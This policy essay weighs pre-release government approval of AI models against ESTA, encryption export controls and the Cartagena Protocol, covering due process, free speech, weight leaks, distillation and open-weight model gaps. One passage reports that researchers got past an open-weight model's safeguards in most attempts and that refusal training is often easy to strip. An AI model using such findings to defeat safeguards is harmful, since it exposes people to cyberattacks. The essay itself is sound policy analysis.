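Sudden withdrawal can harm customers who rely on a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the insurer in Osaka receives 5,000 claims a day and processes them all with the model. Its staff can process only 1,000 a day by hand. If the model were unavailable for 18 days, the length of the June order, the insurer would fall behind by 18 × 4,000 = 72,000 claims. If the restored model could handle 6,000 a day, the insurer would need another 72 days to catch up.

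A substitute model that processed 4,000 claims a day would prevent the backlog, provided the insurer had already tested it on Japanese contracts. The authority could reduce the harm by requiring providers to keep an older approved model running and by telling customers that an approval might end early.

### What a refused developer could do

Most proposals for approving AI models offer a refused developer no equivalent of the visa interview. Unlike a traveller refused an ESTA, however, the developer can change the system that the authority refused. Anthropic regained permission to offer Fable 5 after it trained a new classifier, but it had to negotiate privately with officials who had published no procedure.

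Letting developers simply resubmit a model would also give an unsafe one more chances to pass the tests by luck. If its chance of passing were 20% each time, it would have a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵). The authority would therefore need to consider the earlier failures along with the latest result.

A better second stage would gather new evidence, as the visa interview does. Different examiners could read the model's reasoning in the runs that caused concern, question the engineers, and repeat the tests with the safeguards on. Meanwhile, the developer might offer the model to a few trusted customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. OpenAI accepted that arrangement but did not want it to become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

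The second stage would have to be fairly quick. A tourist wrongly refused an ESTA usually loses a few hundred dollars, but a developer may have spent hundreds of millions on its model and could lose customers to a competitor every week it waits. An AI authority therefore has more reason than CBP to do its first check carefully.

### Favouritism, content and retaliation

If the criteria are unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether officials refused a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its developer. PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, calling the approvals of June 2026 an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

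The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a "trusted partner" with early access to new models before an election. A president could also hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's that his family had invested in. Or officials could require a company to change what its model says about politics before releasing it.

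Concern about political content also comes from the right. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, Loesel (2026) argues that a government that controls a company's access to revenue can extract concessions. Officials might first ask for safeguards against hacking, and a later administration might ask a developer to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel prefers voluntary testing by CAISI.

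These are warnings about what officials could do, and neither organisation documents a case of officials demanding political changes to a model before its release. There is stronger evidence of possible retaliation. Before the June order, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models, and the company was still fighting that label in court when the order came. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Officials may still have had a sound security reason, but without published criteria they could not easily show it.

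### The case for secrecy and speed

Officials have good reasons to keep parts of a security review secret. If they published their hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers might learn which systems the government considers vulnerable. Officials may also need to act before they can explain themselves fully. The Commerce Department's private letters, for example, avoid the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally needs. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes the slowness of ordinary agency procedure as one of the largest obstacles to approving AI models by regulation.

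Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the review applies to them. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports that even the basic rules are currently secret and that the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing to enforce its request for information about them.

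Under the VWP statute, DHS can suspend a member country without warning if intelligence reveals an imminent threat from that country. DHS must then notify the country, justify the suspension as far as it can without exposing intelligence sources, and restore membership once the danger is no longer imminent. A similar rule for AI would let officials withdraw a model without warning but require them to explain the decision to its developer afterwards.

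Slower procedures can also improve a decision. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites President Trump's first travel ban in 2017, which took effect so abruptly that it applied to passengers already in the air. After legal challenges, the administration issued a narrower version, which the Supreme Court upheld.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What the developer gains | What could still go wrong |
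|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | It can tell whether it needs approval and what would lead to refusal | Officials may apply the criteria unevenly |
| Deadline | It can plan a release | Officials may refuse a model because they ran out of time |
| Written reasons | It can correct the fault or dispute it | The reasons may be too vague to answer |
| Court review | A judge can overturn the decision | The case may outlast the restriction, and judges often defer to officials on security |

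A refused developer needs written reasons most, because without them it can't use the other remedies well. CBP's trusted-traveller programmes, for example, speed approved travellers through border checks. Unlike ESTA, they let people ask CBP to reconsider a refusal or revocation, and CBP explains how in its decision letter, according to GAO. But an immigration lawyer writing in AILA's *Trusted Traveler Program Fumbles* describes clients who did not know what they had done wrong. Officials typically replied that no change was warranted and told them to request their records, which often produced nothing useful.

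Court review is a stronger remedy but a slow one. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over Fable 5 was only a week old when Lutnick withdrew the order. A judge could hear urgent cases within days and examine classified evidence in private, but Congress would probably have to provide for this. The Center for American Progress also suggests letting Congress override a restriction. An override would ordinarily need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, so it would rarely succeed against the president's own decision.

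Congress could not safely copy ESTA's ban on court review. Foreigners abroad have very little constitutional claim to enter the United States, whereas an American developer has property and speech rights it can defend in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that the government must define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. If a developer acquired that interest only on approval, it would have a stronger claim to a hearing when officials withdrew approval than when they refused it at the start.

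The remedies could work together. Officials might suspend a dangerous model at once, give the developer written reasons within three days, and need a judge's approval to extend the suspension beyond a month. They could put secret details in an annex for the judge and for company lawyers with security clearance.

### Approval before publication as a free-speech problem

Because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech, US courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", in which the government stops speech before publication. Whether this prevents compulsory approval of AI models depends partly on whether a model or its output counts as speech.

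Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights mainly serve as instructions to a machine. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a Lawfare article by legal scholars about a California bill that the governor later vetoed, makes the related argument that no human writes a model's weights or can read them. It adds that a chatbot's answers are not its developer's speech either, because developers build chatbots to say almost anything, including things that nobody at the company believes.

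Salib (2024) compares asking an AI a question to asking a person, whose answer is not the asker's speech. But Salib accepts that the First Amendment gives some weaker protection to tools people use to speak. The *Lawfare* scholars expect courts to require that a safety rule serve a substantial public interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and restrict speech no more than necessary. They think the California bill would have passed this test, but that a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would fail.

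Another essay in Lawfare disagrees, arguing that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because developers make them from human expression and use them to produce more of it. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that its rule is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Preventing a major cyberattack would probably count as a compelling interest, but a rule that delayed every powerful model, dangerous or not, might be too broad.

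Precedent doesn't settle how far the First Amendment protects AI models. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the export licences the government required for encryption software, and lower courts treated his source code as speech. Mark and Scher stress that the appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version a machine runs, and that its ruling does not bind other courts. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even if it protects more, they expect courts to allow an approval system with adequate procedures.

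The Supreme Court described such procedures in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), when it struck down a state law that required cinemas to get a censor's approval for each film. The Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove there that the film is not protected speech, and that the court must rule promptly. In 2002 the Court held that permits for events in Chicago's parks did not need all these safeguards, because officials issued them without regard to what anyone would say.

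Testing whether a model can break into a computer network looks more like the park permit, while demanding that a model change its answers about the president would look like film censorship. If officials kept their criteria secret, they would find it harder to convince a judge that they had only tested for abilities such as hacking and had not censored the model's answers. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

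The current American framework would be harder to challenge on these grounds because it is voluntary. A developer that delayed a release at the government's request would first have to persuade a court that it had no real choice.

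## Why copying breaks the comparison

If the officer in Chicago refuses the German engineer, the airline has to take her back, and she is then no longer in the United States. A model is a file that can be copied, so an authority could approve one copy and later find thousands more on computers whose owners it could not identify.

### What ESTA takes for granted

The travel system relies on assumptions about people that were too obvious to need writing into the statute. How many of them also hold for an AI model depends on how the developer releases it.

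| What ESTA takes for granted | Hosted access | Weights given to selected partners | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approval covers one body | No, but the provider controls every copy | No, because each partner can make more copies | No |
| The body is in one place | Nearly, since the provider knows which data centres it uses | Only if every partner keeps to the terms | No |
| It passes a port of entry | Yes, because every request goes through the provider | Once, on delivery | Once, on upload |
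| The government can send it home | Yes, by having the provider switch it off | Only if every partner deletes its copies and none has leaked | No |

A mistaken ESTA approval lets one person travel, while a mistaken approval of a hosted model gives every customer access at once. But the provider can also withdraw access from everyone at once, as Anthropic did when it disabled Fable 5 on the night of the June order.

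A developer that sends model weights to partners gives up some control over them. It can write contracts that limit where each partner keeps the weights and who may use them, and an authority could make those terms a condition of approval. Withdrawing the approval later is harder, because an inspector can confirm that a partner has deleted the weights from a server, but not that nobody copied them first.

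An open-weight release gives up the rest, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the loss as permanent. Users benefit, because no provider can change or retire a model they have downloaded. If the insurer in Osaka had processed its claims with a downloaded model, an 18-day suspension would not have created a backlog.

### How long a refusal would last

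Refusing to authorise a closed model keeps its abilities out of general use only until somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable one. Several groups have measured how long that takes.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a general index of ability. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day each day since. It will shrink when somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

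The research group Epoch AI uses its own index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a version of it to hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares how long a task each kind of model can handle.

| Measurement | What it compares | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best model from any country | 93 days |
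| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so its own figures show open-weight models catching up. Barry's later figure is at the top of AISI's new range, which makes the trend less certain. The sources also differ on whether hacking ability spreads faster or slower than general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the open-weight model, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, was similar overall to a closed model from December 2025 but similar in hacking to one from February 2026.

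The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can train models on public questions, or close copies of them, without making the models equally good at other tasks. All these comparisons also leave out closed models that the leading companies have built but not released.

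An authority should therefore expect that refusing a model will keep a general ability from the public for a few months, perhaps somewhat longer. That is much shorter than the two years an ESTA approval lasts, and the refused developer might reasonably ask why its model should stay off the market once an equally capable one is free to download.

### Modified versions

Anyone can train a published model file further and publish the result. Some people make the model better at law or Portuguese. Others undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, which AISI describes as often easy.

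A short pause can do little about this, as the release of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, showed. In August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's hosted models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, but AISI also reported that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of earlier open-weight models.

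Modification also makes a model's country of origin harder to establish. In July, Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models. A ministry in Tokyo that screened models by origin could receive an application from a Californian company for a model first developed in Beijing. The ministry would have to ask each applicant which weights it had started from, and the applicant might have bought them already modified from someone else.

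A government could try to ban the publication of model weights. According to Mozilla, Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would not have covered Z.ai and Moonshot, which published two of the year's strongest open-weight models from China.

### The chance of at least one leak

A developer that does not publish its model's weights can still lose control of them by sharing them with recipients it has chosen. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a language model, to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later somebody posted them on a file-sharing network. In January 2024 a model belonging to the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

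Suppose a developer gives a model's weights to n partners, and each leaks them with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that no partner leaks them is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Partners holding the weights | Chance of a leak if p = 1% | Chance of a leak if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |

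Nobody knows the true value of p, but the numbers of partners are realistic. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with 11 founding partners and 40 other organisations, according to Just Security, and SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that roughly 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in June. Those organisations received access to the models but not the weights. If Anthropic had sent the weights to all of the roughly 100 organisations, and each had been 99% reliable, a leak would have been more likely than not.

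If each of 50 partners has a 1% chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak rises to 78% when they keep the weights for three years.

The harm from ESTA errors grows roughly in proportion to their number. CBP expects about 14.5 million applications a year. If it wrongly approved one dangerous person for every million applications, 14 or 15 such people would set out for the United States each year, and each would still have to pass an officer. With model weights, the first leak does most of the damage, because everyone who wants the file can then copy it from whoever has it. An authority should therefore judge a partner scheme by the chance of any leak at all, since the scheme could fail even if its average partner were very reliable.

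The assumption that partners leak independently is often wrong. If all 50 kept the file with the same cloud company, and the only danger were a 1% chance of a break-in there, the overall risk would be 1%. Partners that use the same security software or train their staff the same way would fall between that case and full independence. With 50 partners at 1% each, the chance of at least one leak is between 1% and 50%, however their failures are related.

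Partners also differ in how careful they are. If 49 of them had a 1% risk and one had a 20% risk, the overall chance would be 51%, so removing the weakest partner would help more than small improvements at the others. A capable attacker would look for the weakest partner. Adding members to the list could then raise p itself, because the attacker would have more partners to try and could learn from each failure.

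### Theft from the developer

The developer also holds a copy of the weights, and a thief may prefer to steal that one. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger security with its new model, Claude Opus 4. One measure limits how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights, so a large file takes longer to steal. A one-terabyte file would take a little over two hours to copy at a gigabit a second. At a hundredth of that speed it would take about nine days, giving staff more time to notice. Anthropic did not claim that these protections would stop an insider with extensive access or a state that specifically targeted the company.

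Theft does not necessarily spread a model as widely as publication does, because a government that stole the weights would have good reason to keep them to itself. But nobody would be monitoring how that government used the model, and it could take as long as it liked to remove the safeguards.

The authority might not find out about the theft. The thief could avoid any host that checks hashes, and a reporting rule like California's can leave out a theft that injures nobody.

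### Distillation

A rival can use distillation to acquire some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. This means questioning a strong "teacher" model and training a "student" model on the useful answers. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, producing 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The example comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

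Developers everywhere use distillation, often to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of doing this on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), their joint advisory, alleges that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and think the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

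The same week, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. An American official told Reuters that in private talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard method but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, though they made no concrete commitment.

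Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. The same American official said Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The public evidence does not settle the matter, and some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Epoch AI dates their releases to August and September 2025. The agencies also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to the investor Tunguz, and by then Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total because of the June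 order. Moonshot could have collected a lot of data in that time and continued training until it published the weights, but it must already have built most of the model by other means.

The two people's account therefore seems more plausible than the claim that distillation is the core of everything. A student model still needs a good underlying design and a lot of computing power, and Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. But it can transfer selected skills, and one of those skills might be the reason an authority refused a model.

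Distillation defeats an approval scheme in a way that theft does not, because the student model has its own weights and no hash connects it with its teacher. An authority could approve a hosted model, supervise the provider closely, and find a year later that some of the model's abilities were in a model anyone could download. Screening customers would help only a little. The agencies describe a grey market of intermediaries, or "transfer stations", that pass on requests and hide their origin, as well as bulk subscriptions that teams of developers share.

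The agencies recommend that American companies look for unusual patterns of use, share what they learn with one another, and subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers. Changing the answers would make them less useful for training a copy, but it could also harm an honest customer suspected by mistake. A company that asks thousands of difficult questions a day may only be testing its own product. It would get worse answers without knowing why, whereas a traveller refused an ESTA knows about the refusal and can apply for a visa.

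### What a delay can still buy

Even if an ability will spread anyway, checking a model before release may still be worthwhile for the time it gains. The best example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to trusted defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and a comparable open-weight model, GLM-5.3, arrived about five months after the announcement. The comparison covers only the ability to build complete attacks without human help, not the models' general capabilities.

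Defenders found the 10,000 vulnerabilities, but each one remains dangerous until someone has repaired it and users have installed the repair. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this last step with Firefox in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Mozilla publishes the code for a security fix before the updated browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from the published fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 in computing. A burst of repairs can therefore help attackers for a while, if they have a capable model and users are slow to update. The head start is most valuable when software companies use it both to find more flaws and to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and users installing it.

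Delay can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe complained that the government had denied defenders the most advanced model just as attackers gained an open-weight one that was nearly as good. This is a strong objection to the June order, which cut off almost everyone, but a weaker one to a staged release that gives defenders the model first. Even then, a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may not get early access.

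How much time a delay gains depends partly on how far Washington is right that rivals rely on distillation. Suppose defenders get a model on 1 January and the public gets it on 31 January. A rival that learns from the public version cannot start until then, so its open-weight model may also arrive 30 days later. A rival that relies on its own research will publish on its original schedule. In that case the delay only keeps attackers from using the hosted version for a month, and they would have faced its safeguards there.

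A month's delay can take away much of a developer's lead. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. If a 30-day review had delayed Fable 5.1 and Moonshot had kept to its own timetable, Anthropic would have had only 34 days on the market before an equally capable model became free to download.

### Hosted services and scarce chips

Defenders of advance checks can also reply that most people prefer hosted services, and that a company hosting other developers' open-weight models can check that those models are approved. This is a good answer where harm grows with the number of users. If a model gives bad medical advice, keeping it off the large hosted services will prevent most of the damage.

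Attackers are a small minority, however, and one may be enough. Saxe expects criminals to set up their own hosting services for open-weight models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords to one another. Attackers could then have the convenience of a hosted model without any checks.

Ordinary customers' preference for closed models may also weaken. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, which caused a stir in January 2025. But they consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

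The hardware requirement is harder to get around. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even if a user compresses each to four bits, or half a byte, the file is 1.4 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 18 chips. In practice the user would want three servers with eight chips each, which few people have at home.

A company or a well-funded criminal group could rent this hardware. Twenty-four H100s have about 3% of the computing power that counts as significant under the November export rule, so the rule would not cover them. At an invented price of $3 per chip per hour, they would cost $72 an hour. Smaller models need less hardware. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, has about 1.1 trillion parameters and would barely fit on a single eight-chip server after the same compression, though it might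 lose some quality.

Scarce chips limit how many people an unapproved host can serve and make it hard to train a rival model from scratch. They are less of an obstacle to someone who needs a model only briefly. In AISI's tests, a long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, it would have cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, which got as far into the network as Opus 4.5 did, and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

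## Advance clearance for encryption software and living modified organisms

Governments already run clearance systems for things that can be copied or can reproduce. US export rules cover encryption software, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, an international treaty, covers living modified organisms such as genetically modified seeds. ESTA clears one traveller at a time, whereas officials in both these systems clear a type, meaning one product or one modified organism, and the decision covers any number of copies.

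### Encryption controls in the 1990s

In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a State Department licence to export it. In practice only weak versions were easy to export, typically those with a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez decrypted a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser by trying possible keys on about 120 computers for eight days.

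In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Customs investigators examined for about three years whether he had exported it illegally, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, which anyone could export. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a printed edition of a later version and turned it back into working software.

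President Clinton moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export rules in 1996. In May 1999 an appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein in his free-speech lawsuit over the licence requirement, but the full court withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the department loosened the rules to let companies export ordinary products with keys of any length to most countries after one technical review. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption by then, and American companies complained of losing customers to them.

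The old limits were meant to keep foreigners' encryption weak, but years later they also left Americans exposed. In 2015 researchers showed that many websites and browsers still accepted the weak export keys, and that an attacker could trick them into using one.

### License Exception ENC

A license exception lets a company export a controlled product without applying for a licence, provided it meets certain conditions. The one for encryption is License Exception ENC, and BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* sets out how it works:

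1. The company works out which category its product belongs to. It can classify most ordinary products itself and export them at once.
2. For a more sensitive product, it sends BIS a classification request with answers to a technical questionnaire. A coordinator at Fort Meade in Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters, also reviews the request.
3. It waits 30 days. If BIS has not told it by then that the product is ineligible, it may start exporting.
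4. It reports afterwards. Companies list many of their self-classified products once a year. For the most sensitive products, they report twice a year on who bought them and how many.

BIS's *License Exception ENC* explains that the company can begin exporting many products to a list of friendly countries as soon as it has filed its request. The list includes Japan, Australia, New Zealand and most of Europe. A buyer also qualifies if its headquarters is in a listed country. For other buyers, the terms depend on the product and on whether the buyer is a government.

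| Product | Buyers in listed countries | Private buyers elsewhere | Government buyers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most ordinary products | At once | At once | At once |
| Encryption chips, libraries and toolkits | On filing | 30 days after filing | 30 days after filing |
| Tools for breaking into networks | On filing | 30 days after filing | Licence needed |
| Products that let customers insert their own encryption | On filing | Licence needed | Licence needed |

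The exception does not apply at all to embargoed countries such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea.

A German bank and a Brazilian bank can therefore buy the same toolkit, but the Brazilian bank may have to wait a month. The list of countries affects the timing, as designation does in the VWP, but officials examine the product, not the bank.

The exception also lets an American company give foreign employees encryption source code for its internal work without prior review, unless they are nationals of an embargoed country. By contrast, Lutnick's order of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's own foreign staff.

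### Silence, updates and published code

If BIS does not answer within 30 days, the company can go ahead, as a developer could under OpenAI's proposal for testing AI models. But BIS has more control over the deadline than OpenAI's evaluator would. It can put a request on hold while it gets more information, and those days do not count towards the 30. It can also ask technical questions after the 30 days, so an overworked examiner who misses the deadline can still catch a problem later. If the company doesn't reply within 14 days, BIS can suspend or revoke its right to use the exception for that product.

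A company needs a new classification if it changes how the encryption works in a way that affects eligibility, but not for patches, name changes or most upgrades. If it only makes the key longer, it can export the product without another review once it certifies to BIS and the Fort Meade coordinator that nothing else has changed.

That last rule would be risky for AI. Specialists know fairly well how a longer key affects the strength of a standard encryption method, but retraining a model has no such predictable effect. Officials therefore could not rely on a developer's certificate that it had changed only the training data.

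BIS has required less of exporters over time. According to its *Encryption Export Controls* (2010), from June 2010 companies could export most mass-market products as soon as they had registered electronically, instead of waiting 30 days for a technical review. They then reported on those products once a year. BIS dropped the registration requirement in 2016.

Published source code gets the lightest treatment and needs no classification request. From 2000, authors who published encryption code had to notify officials, but since 2021 this has applied only to code that uses non-standard encryption. The AI Diffusion Rule similarly exempted published weights. The exemption makes sense because officials can't control who downloads a public file, but it also lets a company avoid review by publishing its code or weights.

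### What the government kept

The controls gave the NSA technical descriptions of many sensitive products, often before most foreign customers could buy them, but did not keep strong encryption from foreigners. The half-yearly reports add buyers' names and addresses, which could help an intelligence agency work out which products a foreign telephone network uses. They leave out free and anonymous downloads, so officials know much less about who uses free software.

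A company still needs a licence to sell network-penetration tools to government buyers outside the listed countries, as BIS guidance confirms. It also can't use the exception for such tools if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use them on other people's systems without permission.

This is a useful precedent for regulating hacking ability in AI models, because it shows that a government can regulate software for breaking into computers without restricting ordinary software such as word processors. But a penetration tool has a recognisable purpose and a small market, whereas an AI model that can find a way into a network can also draft letters. An authority would therefore have to decide when an ability makes the whole model sensitive.

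### The Cartagena Protocol

The Cartagena Protocol lets the importing country decide whether to accept living modified organisms. Governments adopted it in Montreal in January 2000, and it now has 173 members. The United States has not joined.

The text, published by the Convention on Biological Diversity (2000), defines a living organism as anything biological that can transfer or replicate genetic material, including viruses and sterile organisms. A living modified organism is one with a new combination of genetic material produced with modern biotechnology. The strictest procedure, advance informed agreement, applies before the first deliberate shipment of such an organism, such as seed for planting, for release into the importing country's environment.

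Suppose a Brazilian company wants to sell modified maize seed to farmers in Kenya, and the Kenyan authority receives the company's written notification on 1 March. In it, the company describes the maize, how its developers modified it and what farmers will use it for. The company also includes an existing risk assessment and states whether Brazil restricts the maize.

Kenya has 90 days, until 30 May, to acknowledge the notification and state whether it is complete. It also tells the company whether to wait for written consent. The Protocol also allows an importing country to let the company ship if at least 90 days pass without an objection, but Kenya would have to choose this looser rule expressly.

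Kenyan officials then assess the risks to biological diversity, taking human health into account. They can require the exporter to do the assessment and to pay for it. By 26 November, 270 days after the notification arrived, Kenya must approve the maize, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the deadline by a stated period. Days spent waiting for the company's answers do not count towards the 270.

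If Kenya misses the deadline, the exporter still does not have its consent and must wait, as a traveller must while her ESTA is pending. Kenya must give reasons for any decision except an unconditional approval. The Protocol also allows it to act without scientific certainty to avoid or reduce possible harm.

The approval can cover later shipments of the same maize. Kenya can change its decision at any time in light of new scientific evidence, but must explain why within 30 days. The company can ask for a review if circumstances change or new evidence appears, and Kenya must answer within 90 days. ESTA does not give refused travellers a review or reasons they can dispute.

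Countries can exempt certain imports from the full procedure or let a shipment arrive at the same time as its notification. Organisms in transit or for use in a closed laboratory don't need advance agreement. Organisms meant for food, animal feed or processing don't need it either and have a simpler procedure, but a farmer may be able to plant modified maize imported as feed.

### The shared clearing-house

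Parties to the Cartagena Protocol publish their laws, final decisions and summaries of risk assessments in an online database called the Biosafety Clearing-House. If South Africa has already assessed a modified maize, Kenyan officials can read the summary before deciding whether Kenya's soil, insects and wild plants change the risks.

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Analysis of Information for the Assessment and Review* (2020) counted 2,428 decisions in the database in January 2020, up from 876 eight years earlier. Parties had made 2,134 of these decisions and published 2,055 accompanying risk assessments. The database includes decisions on food and feed as well as on release into the environment.

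Companies can ask officials to keep commercial information confidential, but not the general description of the organism, the summary of the risk assessment or the emergency plans. An AI authority could likewise publish a model's purpose and main test results while withholding the test questions and the weights. The ministry in Tokyo could then start from another government's findings and spend its time on Japanese contracts and safeguards.

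### Whether countries comply

Countries have used the full procedure less than the size of the database suggests. In the 2020 analysis, only 19 Parties, or 21% of those compared, had received a notification about release into the environment during the latest reporting period. Fifteen Parties had made a decision on such a notification. Of these, seven reported approving an import with conditions, two reported approving one without conditions, and two reported prohibiting one.

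Many governments also lacked the means to run the system. Of the Parties compared, 55% had fully introduced the necessary laws and other measures. Almost all had permanent biosafety staff, but only 47% said they had enough. The long deadlines probably help these governments, since a country with two specialists can take nine months and still keep its right to refuse.

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026) shows that 135 Parties, or 78%, had filed the latest national report by June 2026, but 13 Parties had still not named an authority to handle notifications. Papua New Guinea had not filed any of its last three reports, despite a formal caution in an earlier round. The committee then recommended that the Parties ask it to consider possible measures.

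The United States can threaten a VWP member with the loss of visa-free travel, but members of the Cartagena Protocol have nothing as valuable to lose if they miss a deadline. The committee therefore mostly writes letters, arranges online meetings and helps governments draft laws. This approach works, but slowly. Belize and Libya, which had received the same caution as Papua New Guinea, filed their missing reports after an international fund offered to pay for preparing them.

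Countries are also still working out how to judge the risks of living modified organisms. In October 2026 a UN conference in Yerevan, which included a meeting of the Protocol's Parties, adopted decisions on assessing those risks and on synthetic biology, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

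### When a modified organism escapes

The Protocol covers organisms that cross borders by accident. A country that learns of a release likely to cause significant harm elsewhere must immediately notify the affected countries, describe the organism and consult them about emergency measures. If a shipment was illegal, the affected country can ask the country of origin to take back or destroy the organisms at its own expense.

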